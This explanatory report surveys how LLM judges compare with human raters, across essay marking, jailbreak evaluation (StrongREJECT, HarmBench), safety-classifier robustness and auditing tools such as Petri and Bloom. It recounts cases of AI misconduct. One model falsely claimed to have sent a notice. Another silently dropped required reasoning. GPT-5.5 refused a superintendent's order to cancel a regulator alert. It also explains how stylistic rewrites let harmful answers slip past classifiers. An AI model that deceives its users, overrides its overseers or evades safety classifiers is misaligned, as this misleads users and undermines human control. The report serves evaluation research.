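The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, also relies on people. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on each project with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. When success rates are this low, an automated grader that passes even a small share of bad work would substantially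 overestimate them. If it recognised every acceptable project but also passed 10% of the unacceptable ones, it would score Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% + 0.1 × 84.2% ≈ 24%.

### University essays

Universities have spent much longer than AI developers trying to make expert judgments consistent. Examiners follow written criteria, and their marks determine students' degrees. *AI in University Assessment* (2026), a study led by the University of Cambridge, examined whether AI models could reproduce those marks. The researchers collected 761 psychology essays by 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan, which examiners had marked between 2022 and 2025. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Student Voice AI's *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026).

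The models chose the same class as the examiners for 35 to 65% of the essays. British universities use five classes: first, upper second (2:1), lower second (2:2), third and fail. Durham University's *Using AI for marking* gives match rates of about 63% for Cambridge, 53% for Nottingham and 35% for Manchester Metropolitan.

Whether 63% agreement is good depends on how common each class is. Human examiners also disagree, especially near a boundary. Marks of 69 and 70 fall into different classes, while 60 and 69 fall into the same one. The 63% should therefore be compared with how often a second examiner, who has not seen the first one's mark, chooses the same class.

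The models graded the best and worst essays least accurately, giving them marks too close to the middle. A model that does this can have a low match rate even if it ranks essays perfectly. A hypothetical example is a model whose mark is always halfway between the examiner's mark and 62.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 74 (first) | 66 (2:1) | 58 (2:2) | 44 (third) |
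| Model | 68 (2:1) | 64 (2:1) | 60 (2:1) | 53 (2:2) |

The order is the same, but only one of the four classes matches, and the student who earned a first doesn't get one. If this were the only problem, a university could correct it by spreading the marks out again. The large differences between the three universities suggest that each would need its own correction.

Spreading out the marks would not help if the model bases them on the wrong things. ThePrint's *Can AI grade better than professors?* reports that the models gave higher marks to longer essays with more complex vocabulary and sentences. Good students may write such essays more often, so some of the extra marks could be deserved. But a student who knew about this pattern could gain marks by writing more elaborately, much as a developer can gain VMAF points by sharpening a video.

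Repeating the marking, or checking one model's marks against another's, would not reveal the problem either. The University of Cambridge says that the models gave an essay the same or similar marks each time, and that the models' marks were much closer to each other than to the examiners' marks.

The direction of the error varies. In a separate study led by Cardiff University researchers, AI models marked essays higher than people did, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*. The researchers advise against using language models to grade extended written work.

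### Checkable criteria and the work as a whole

Rubrics work best when meeting every criterion guarantees that the work is good. Starace and colleagues wrote each PaperBench rubric as a tree of requirements, so that meeting all the requirements under a broader one also satisfies the broader one. This is possible because the paper being replicated fixes in advance what a successful replication has to produce.

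Charts are much harder to grade with a rubric. When Hong and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it included so much information that the chart was too cluttered to communicate anything effectively. Epoch's own designer made a simple, clean chart. A rubric that gave a point for each fact shown could have favoured the cluttered version, even though the extra facts made it worse. A criterion for clarity would help, but to apply it the judge would have to assess the chart as a whole, and the rubric was supposed to avoid that kind of judgment.

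Averages can also hide fatal errors. Suppose a market report meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria but uses sales figures from the wrong year. It scores 95% even though it is useless. Giving the failed criterion more weight only lowers the score, so the rubric has to make meeting that criterion a condition of passing. Rubric writers therefore have to know in advance which errors are fatal, and new models can make errors that no one has thought of.

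A practical compromise is to report the two kinds of judgment separately. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, does this in AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office tasks. It measures how many rubric items a model meets, then compares models' work in pairs on quality of analysis and presentation. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower overall but tied for first on presentation. A buyer who cares mainly about correct figures can ignore the presentation score. They can also trust the rubric score more, because a judge's taste is less likely to affect its ruling on whether a figure is correct.

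GDPval's results suggest that the distinction matters for human experts too, since they praised GPT-5 mainly for accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 for formatting and layout. Some faults in presentation are also easy for a program to detect, such as the stray black squares in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, which disappeared when the researchers told the model to inspect its work. A program would have more difficulty judging whether a slide will persuade a client.

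### When experts disagree as much as the grader does

The case for keeping experts is weaker if they often disagree with each other. By GDPval's measure, its experts disagreed with each other about 29% of the time, and the automated grader disagreed with an expert 34% of the time. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. A company that would otherwise have one expert grade the work once might lose little accuracy by using an automated grader, and it could afford to grade far more work.

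Averaging verdicts improves expert grading more than it improves an automated grader with a constant bias. For each GDPval task, three experts graded each of a model's three attempts, giving nine verdicts. Running the automated grader nine times would not remove a preference for OpenAI's style. The automated grader and a human expert could therefore agree with another expert almost equally often, even if the average of many experts ranked models much better.

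Automated judges and experts sometimes agree. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper that compared AI-written reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid human experts. An AI judge preferred the AI-written reviews in the large majority of cases. Former journal editors who didn't know which reviews were which mostly preferred them too, which suggests that the AI judge's preference wasn't just another example of models favouring AI writing.

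The editors' verdicts make it much harder to dismiss the AI judge's overall result as self-preference. But they don't show that the judge can tell which of two AI-written reviews is better, since a judge that always chose the AI's review over the human's would also agree with the editors most of the time. The judge and the editors also assessed only the reviews, not their effect on the papers. To find out which reviews are more useful, researchers would have to give them to the authors and compare the revised papers.

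## Labelling harmful and deceptive behaviour in AI systems

Researchers looking for dangerous behaviour in AI systems may have to search thousands of outputs to find a handful of cases, whereas experts who grade professional work usually find plenty of both good and bad examples. The researchers therefore rely on LLM judges, or smaller language models trained as classifiers, to label the outputs.

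Some labels record whether a model gave real help with something harmful, and others record whether it deceived its user. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated office task in which Claude Opus 4.8 told a director that it had sent a compliance notice to two people. The model had no email tool and had only written a file. The record of its actions proves that the statement was false, but not whether the model was lying or confused. Developers also want to know how severe an episode was, which depends on what would have happened if the task had been real.

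### Why an answer without a refusal can be harmless

A jailbreak is a change to a request that gets a model to answer something it would normally refuse. Its attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. Early studies often counted an attempt as successful if the answer contained no stock phrase of refusal, such as "I'm sorry". This check is easy to run, but an answer can contain no refusal and still be useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that translated requests into a rarely used language. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent.

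In their alternative, StrongREJECT, an LLM judge decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 or 0, and both ratings run from 0 to 1. A response scores zero if it is a refusal or if it is neither specific nor convincing.

To validate the judge, Souly and colleagues hired five people through a data-labelling company to rate 1,361 answers that four models had given to requests altered by 17 jailbreaks. The researchers used the median of the five ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, as the human criterion. Three of the models gave few harmful answers, so they included Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety behaviour, as the fourth. The last column of the table shows how well each evaluator ranked the jailbreaks used against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

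| Evaluator | Average excess over human score | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers people scored above zero | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, LLM judge | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
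| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

Refusal matching greatly overestimated the harm and tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks which suppress refusals also make models less capable. They tested this by using the jailbreaks on Dolphin, which answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, and on GPT-4o with harmless multiple-choice questions. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at suppressing refusals tended to produce worse answers. Refusal matching still scores such jailbreaks highly because it only checks whether the model refused.

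OpenAI's moderation service had a smaller average error than GPT-4 Judge even though it missed most of the harm, apparently because people gave about three-quarters of the answers a score of zero.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a classifier on GPT-4's labels and tested it against human labels for 600 answers. The classifier matched 93.2% of the human labels, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 judge from earlier work and 69.9% for refusal matching. They found that the success rate measured by refusal matching could change by up to 30% depending on how long an answer they let the model write. Earlier papers had used different lengths, so their results weren't comparable.

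Mazeika and colleagues then tested the evaluators on unusual material: answers that began with a refusal but went on to comply, harmless text, and harmful text unrelated to the request. Refusal matching labelled 28% to 45% of these examples correctly, depending on the type, and HarmBench's classifier labelled 93% to 98% correctly.

Mazeika and colleagues expected developers of attacks and defences to tune their methods to any classifier they could use, so HarmBench provides a second classifier for development and reserves the main one for the final evaluation. On the human-labelled answers, the second classifier made 51 errors and the main one 41, including 26 on the same answers. If the errors were unrelated, only three or four would coincide, so a method tuned to one classifier will probably exploit some of the other's weaknesses too. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless consider the two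 classifiers distinct enough.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT define harm differently. HarmBench counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as harmful, even if the resulting code has errors, while StrongREJECT gives a useless attempt a low score. HarmBench's definition is better for testing safety training, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe, but StrongREJECT's is better for estimating how much a jailbreak would help a criminal.

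### When the answers change

Both validations used the models and jailbreaks of their time. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety classifiers stay accurate when only the writing style changes. They had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in three ordinary styles. In a human check, 99% to 100% of the rewritten answers kept their original labels. The table shows the style that caused the most problems for the classifiers.

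| Classifier | Harmful answers missed: original | Harmful answers missed: rewritten | Safe answers flagged: original | Safe answers flagged: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

On 50 harmful answers, a change in writing style raised the HarmBench classifier's misses from 6 to 18 and WildGuard's from 1 to 6. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is small. Another style slightly improved every classifier's accuracy. A model could therefore look safer than its rival just because it writes differently, even if no one is trying to deceive the classifier.

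*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges do only slightly better than chance when the attack, the model or the topic changes. For example, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's answers to unaltered harmful requests and 58% of another's. The findings are based on 6,642 human labels covering four open models and five kinds of attack.

The paper's title overstates the problem for general use. The researchers screened all the answers with a StrongREJECT classifier, and people labelled only those it flagged, judging 22% of them harmful. Most of the sample therefore consists of answers the classifier wrongly flagged, and it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But an attack success rate counts flagged answers, and counting every flag in this sample as a success would overstate the number of harmful answers more than fourfold.

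False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts and need only one success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a comparison in which an attack of this kind had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The study also tracked human ratings of harm as attacks refined their attempts, in some cases using a judge's verdicts. The ratings stayed largely flat, which suggests that the refinement often added little real harm.

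How well a judge works depends on its design as well as the model behind it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluators, most of them using the same language model, and found that they differed substantially in how well they agreed with people. StrongREJECT and one other evaluator did best, and neither relies on a single overall verdict. Dividing up the judgment probably helps with jailbreaks because it separates the model's willingness to answer from the usefulness of its answer. It doesn't help with every task. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) cites work on question answering in which judges that applied a rubric to the whole answer did at least as well as judges that checked each claim.

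Automated judges can agree with people almost as often as people agree with one another when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators decided whether answers showed a particular violation from a rubric. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The test used only 90 examples, so it provides little evidence about rare violations.

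### Models that audit other models

A jailbreak test can end after one answer, but an AI agent may deceive its user only after many steps. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests for such behaviour automatically. A person writes a short description of a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of the target model's actions, such as the contents of a file it opens. An LLM judge scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and cooperation with misuse, and people review the most worrying transcripts.

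Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each target model on 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, and three judges scored all 362 transcripts. Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models, because the average depends on how many of the scenarios invite a given behaviour. An average deception score of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that a model deceives 10% of its users. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute's red team.

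Petri looks for many kinds of behaviour, while Anthropic's Bloom measures how often a model shows a particular one. Bloom generates scenarios for that behaviour, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) checked its judge by comparing scores from 11 models with human scores on 40 hand-labelled transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the human ones (Spearman correlation 0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75). Opus agreed with people best on very low and very high scores, which is reassuring for a measure that depends on a threshold. Claude models also gave nearly the same score each time they judged the same transcript, whereas GPT-5's scores varied a lot.

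The correlation of 0.86 was measured on 40 transcripts, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.75 to 0.93. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each, which is too few to show how well the judge detects any one of them. Gupta and colleagues had also refined the instructions by correcting mistakes that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 made, which probably gave those two models an advantage.

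Another test of Bloom used no human labels. A model was instructed to show a particular quirk, such as flattery, and its scores were compared with those of the ordinary model. The judge did not see the instruction. Bloom separated the two models for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong tendency, but not that it can measure a subtle one.

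Ahlqvist and colleagues compared automated judges' labels with human labels on whether the target model in 65 Petri transcripts had said it suspected a test. A judge that scored one quality at a time agreed better with the human labels than Petri's standard judge, which scores all qualities at once. An evaluator had already flagged all 65 transcripts as containing such a statement, so the comparison could reveal false alarms but not how many cases the judges miss in unflagged transcripts.

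Each score was the average of ratings from two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes disagreed sharply. One quality they rated was whether the target had put the user's wishes above the operator's instructions. On the Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts from the more realistic audits, Opus 5 never rated this above 4, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it 5 or more 17 times. Opus 5 typically rated the same transcripts as admirable. Some of the disagreement could come from Opus 5 favouring a related model, but the judges may also have applied different standards. If one judge gives a 3 and the other a 7, the average of 5 represents neither view.

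Even perfectly accurate labels would describe only what happened in the simulation. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made the audits more realistic, scores for worrying behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also reports that the context an auditor receives can affect how much bad behaviour it finds. People can check the judge by reading the transcripts, but they need evidence of how the model behaves in real use to check the scenarios.

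### Rare behaviour and false alarms

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are deceptive, and a judge flags 95% of the deceptive outputs (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the honest ones (its specificity). Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 95 of these 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. The judge flags 5.9% of all outputs, so using its flag rate to estimate how common deception is would give almost six times the true figure.

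If the judge's error rates are known, one can correct for this. The flagged rate is made up of true cases and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.9 = 1%.

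The correction subtracts the expected false alarms, which are nearly all of the flags when cases are rare. A small error in the assumed specificity can then be larger than the quantity being measured. The table shows the corrected estimates when a researcher assumes 95% specificity but the true figure is slightly different.

| Real specificity | Estimate when the true rate is 1% | Estimate when the true rate is 30% |
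|---|---|---|
| 94% | 2.1% | 30.8% |
| 95% | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| 96% | −0.1% | 29.2% |

A one-point error in the judge's assumed false positive rate hardly affects the estimate for a common behaviour, but it either doubles the estimate for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of outputs or makes it negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less for rare behaviour. If the judge catches only 85% of the deceptive outputs instead of the assumed 95%, the estimate is still 0.9%.

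Measuring specificity accurately enough takes many human labels. With 200 human-labelled honest outputs, the standard error of a 95% specificity estimate is 1.5 points, which is more than the true rate in the example. Reducing it to a quarter of a point would take about 7,600 such outputs.

More labels don't help correct a classifier's results if they come from the wrong model's answers. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are harmful and the HarmBench classifier has the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured on the original answers in their study. The classifier would flag 42% of all the model's answers. If the model then adopted a style that changes those error rates, the classifier might flag only 29%, although the answers would be just as harmful. Correcting that 29% with the old error rates would give an estimate of 11%, much further from the true 30% than the uncorrected figure.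 Researchers therefore need to measure the error rates separately for each model they compare, and again when a model's style changes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the flagged rate by the share of flags that are correct. In the deception example, this gives 5.9% × 16% = 0.95%, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the cases the judge missed. But the share of correct flags depends on how common the behaviour is. With the same judge and a true rate of 10%, it would be 68% instead of 16%, so a share measured on one model can't be applied to another where the behaviour is more or less common.

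A second judge could remove many of the false alarms if its errors were unrelated to the first judge's. With the same accuracy as the first, it would then confirm about 90 of the 95 correct flags and only 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which nearly all its judges agreed with each other and disagreed with people, so their errors were related.

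### The case for automated labelling

A judge with so many false alarms is poor at measuring how often a model deceives people, but it can be very good at finding examples. A team that reads the 590 flagged outputs will find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, while reading 590 outputs at random would find about six. The flags save a lot of reading for a developer who wants to know whether a model ever does something dangerous, and what led to it.

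Many tests would not happen without automation. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, with 300 transcripts for each combination, or 19,200 in total. A person who spent ten minutes on each transcript would need 3,200 hours, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work, and developers would have replaced the models by then. Gupta and colleagues designed and generated the tests in a few days.

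An automated judge may miss a whole type of behaviour, and a team that reads only the transcripts it flags will never find out. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts helps, although a small sample will probably miss anything rare.

### When people are unsure what to label

The formula for the true rate assumes that the human labels are correct. This is reasonable for an obvious refusal, but much less so for a long record of an agent's work. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' audits, the instructions required the model to write out its reasoning in a set format before every reply. The model did so for seven turns, then silently omitted it for the remaining eleven. A tired reviewer could easily overlook this, and if a judge noticed it, the correct detection would be counted as a false alarm. Reviewers can recheck the cases where they disagree with the judge, but this won't reveal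 anything that both of them missed.

Specialist harm is also difficult to label, because it takes expertise to tell whether an answer would work. Souly and colleagues chose questions to which someone with internet access could find a good answer within an hour, so that ordinary raters could assess the answers. Their validation therefore doesn't show whether StrongREJECT can tell a workable answer to a specialist's question from convincing nonsense. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether a model was willing to help, not whether its help would work. Technical transcripts were among those on which Gupta and colleagues disagreed most with Opus 4.1, but disagreement alone doesn't show which side was wrong.

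Even qualified reviewers may draw the line in different places. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a study of how instructions to pursue profit affect models' behaviour, two reviewers sorted 100 cases into categories and agreed on 76% of them (kappa 0.56). A panel of LLM judges agreed with one reviewer on 76% of the cases and with the other on 90%, so its apparent accuracy would have depended on which reviewer the researchers had hired. The reviewers' kappa rises to 0.81 if near misses count as partial agreement, which means that when they disagreed, they mostly chose neighbouring categories. Such small disagreements do little harm to a ranking of models, but they matter when a developer has to decide whether a model has crossed a fixed limit.

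Human annotators and LLM judges can agree least on the cases that need the most care. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of honest research, all three annotators agreed on 88.3% of 997 answers. They agreed least on covert requests, both with one another and with the LLM judges.

Hiring more reviewers can't settle every disagreement about severity. In another of Ahlqvist and colleagues' audits, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a simulated power station, with instructions to act boldly and put environmental stewardship above everything else. It found that the plant was reporting false figures, alerted the regulator, and refused when the superintendent ordered it to cancel the alert. One reviewer could reasonably call this a serious failure to accept human control, and another could say that the model had followed its instructions. Averaging a hundred such opinions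 would give a precise score, but it wouldn't settle whether the model should have alerted the regulator. The developer has to decide that and put it in the rubric before anyone can say whether a judge has labelled the transcript correctly.

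## Using a few human ratings to correct many automated ones

A developer can use an LLM judge in place of human raters, or have people rate a small sample of outputs and use those ratings to correct the judge's scores on the rest. These uses need different evidence. A judge can be as good as a typical rater and still give a wrong average when used alone, because averaging partly cancels the errors of many raters but not the bias of one judge. A judge that scores outputs much too generously to replace human raters can still reduce the number of human ratings a study needs.

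### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a formal test of whether a model can replace a human rater. The model and at least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The researcher then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining raters. For category labels, closeness on an item is the share of the remaining raters who chose the same label.

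This gives two figures for each person left out:

model's share = share of items on which the model is at least as close to the others as the person

person's share = share of items on which the person is at least as close to the others as the model

A tie counts for both the model and the person. The model beats the person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The model passes if it beats at least half the raters, after correcting for multiple tests.

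Suppose the model and the person are equally close to the consensus on 58 of 100 items, the model is closer on 18, and the person is closer on 24. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.76 and the person's is 0.82, and the difference has a standard error of about 0.065. With an allowance of 0.2, the model wins if its share is reliably above 0.62, the person's share minus the allowance. It is above by 0.14, more than two standard errors, so it wins. With an allowance of 0.1, it is only 0.04 above the threshold, which could be chance. A model can therefore pass even though people are closer to the consensus more often, so passing supports the claim that the model is good enough for its price, but not that it is as good as a person.

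The researchers tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the models could not process images. The table shows how many passed with a simple prompt.

| Dataset | Task | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S | guess the star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | label the sentiment of a restaurant review | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
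| Framing | answer yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 trained | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion | score features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 trained | 2 of 4 |
| WAX | say how two associated words are related | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | rate the quality of prompts | 13 trained | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | assess chatbots' emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| KiloGram | describe abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
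| SummEval | rate summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | choose the better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

Two models passed on SummEval when the prompt included four rated examples, so MT-Bench was the only dataset where no model passed with any prompt. MT-Bench is also where GPT-4 reached its 85% agreement with people. However, the dataset has only 120 items, which makes a win harder to establish.

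Results also varied within a dataset. On skin lesions, all the models passed for colour features but struggled with shape features. On SummEval, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores, yet it passed for one quality, whether a summary was consistent with its source. People gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. Percentage agreement has the same weakness, and Calderon and colleagues describe a way to reweight the items to reduce it.

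The size of the allowance often decides the result. With an allowance above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly every model failed. The rule of thumb gives experts the largest allowance because their time costs the most, but people also tend to hire experts for work where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital could therefore reasonably choose a smaller allowance than the rule suggests.

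### A pass is relative to the raters

The test assumes that its human raters are the right standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that, by their measure, the ideal judge of category labels always gives the raters' majority verdict, even when the majority is wrong. A model that notices an error most raters missed will therefore score below those raters.

Careless raters also make the test easier. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AltRA-Test*, using a successor test that works even if different people label different items. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the model's label, and compare how well the all-human and mixed panels agree. Their measure of agreement corrects for chance, so random labels score about zero. The model passes if they can be statistically confident that it raises disagreement by less than 10%.

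A judge that labels at random should fail the test, but it can pass if people hardly agree with each other. If one of three labels is random, two of the three pairs include it, so agreement falls to about a third of what it was. When people agree at 0.6, agreement falls to 0.2, a loss of 0.4 when the test permits only 0.04. When they agree at 0.1, it falls to about 0.03, a loss of about 0.07, which is within the permitted 0.09. In simulations, random judges began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. Human agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs, including 0.12 for generated images and 0.01 for synthetic voices. The test therefore can't do much to justify using LLM judges to compare AI outputs, which is one of their most common uses.

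People labelled an average of 94% of the images correctly in a set of photographs whose correct labels are known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can identify an adequate substitute for human raters when those raters are mostly right.

The 18 models, some released in 2026, passed in 71 of 201 cases across 20 datasets. The number rises to 95 if each model uses its best prompt, but this somewhat overstates their performance because each had up to five chances. Results varied a lot by task. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90.

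Even a convincing pass shows only that the model can replace one rater, not a panel. Pinson similarly found that a video metric is equivalent to one viewer or three. Neither version of the test separately checks whether the model favours one of the systems under evaluation, so a model could pass and still rank them incorrectly.

### The difference estimator

Suppose a chatbot has answered 10,000 questions. An LLM judge has scored every answer from 0 to 100, and people have scored 100 answers chosen at random. The difference estimator combines the two sets of scores:

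estimate = average judge score on all items + average of (human score − judge score) on the human-rated items

If the judge averages 74 on all the answers and 72 on the sample, where people average 61, the estimated human average for all the answers is 74 + (61 − 72) = 63.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the judge is. Let H be the average score people would give all 10,000 answers, and J the judge's average on them. Over many random samples, the gap between human and judge scores averages H − J, so the estimate averages J + (H − J) = H.

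The same calculation can be written as 61 + (74 − 72). The judge's average score was 2 points lower for the sampled answers than for all the answers, so the sample was probably a little worse than average, and the estimator adds 2 points to the human average to compensate. This works as well with a judge that is 11 points too generous on every answer as with an unbiased one. Unlike the correction for false alarms in labelling, it doesn't require knowing the judge's error rates in advance, because the sample shows the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ones.

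A bad judge makes the estimate less precise, though. For n human ratings and N judge scores on other items, its variance is:

variance = Var(human − judge) / n + Var(judge) / N

If human and judge scores are equally spread out and their correlation is below 0.5, the gap between them varies more than the human scores do. The researcher would then have done better to ignore the judge. The solution is to multiply the adjustment by a weight, w:

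estimate = human average + w × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)

With unlimited judge scores, the variance is now Var(human − w × judge) / n. It is smallest when w is the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge scores. If r is their correlation, this leaves:

variance = Var(human) × (1 − r²) / n

Human ratings alone would have a variance of Var(human) / n, so n ratings now do the work of n / (1 − r²).

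| Correlation between judge and human ratings | What 100 human ratings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

This correlation is for individual ratings of one system's outputs. A metric that ranks systems almost perfectly can have a low correlation at this level and save very few human ratings.

### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians used the difference estimator long before anyone applied it to language models. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used the weighted version to evaluate generated text. They proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric and ratings has a lower worst-case variance. They also collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions, and found that metrics such as ROUGE, which counts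 the words a text shares with a reference, reduced the number of ratings needed by only 7 to 13%.

One reason was that the metrics were poor. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.31 with human judgments of one system's answers, so by the formula, adding it makes 100 ratings about as informative as 111 ratings alone. The other reason was that the ratings were noisy. When people rated the overall quality of summaries, the variance among ratings of the same summary was as large as the variance in quality between summaries. A metric's correlation with single ratings then can't exceed 0.71, so even one that measured the true quality of every summary perfectly would only be equivalent to doubling the number of ratings.

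Chaganty and colleagues reduced this noise by asking people to correct each summary and measuring how much of it they changed. The noise fell to 0.36 times the variance in quality, so a perfect metric could make each human judgment as informative as 3.8 judgments used without a metric. But a corrected summary cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating, and the amount of editing a text needs is not quite the same as its quality.

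*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with confidence intervals for each. The method needs no assumptions about how the automated scores were produced, as long as the model that produced them was not fitted to the human-rated sample. The original version could not adjust how much it relied on the automated scores, so its intervals could be wider than those from human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) added a weight that adapts to the quality of the scores.

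### Why a judge's own verdicts cannot reveal its bias

It would be cheaper to estimate a judge's bias from its own verdicts, without any human ratings. Researchers often try this by adding the length of the answers to a statistical model of the judge's choices. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that it fails if every answer has its own unknown quality. In such a model, the judge's choice between two answers depends on the difference in:

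apparent quality = true quality + c × length

Here c is the judge's bias towards length. If long answers keep winning, the judge may favour length or the long answers may be better. Every value of c can fit the verdicts equally well, given some set of true qualities for the answers. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the comparisons contained no information about c, and collecting 26 times as many did not help.

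This kind of correction depends on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the correction helped when the assumption was nearly true and did harm when better answers tended to be longer. They suggest checking the assumption against a few trusted labels. In 6,000 decisions based on at least ten labels, no harmful correction passed this check, although the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

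A developer can also show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. Since the quality is the same, any consistent preference must be due to length. This requires no human ratings, but it works only for biases that someone has thought of, and only if the feature that triggers the bias can be varied without changing the quality of the answer.

### The factor-of-two limit

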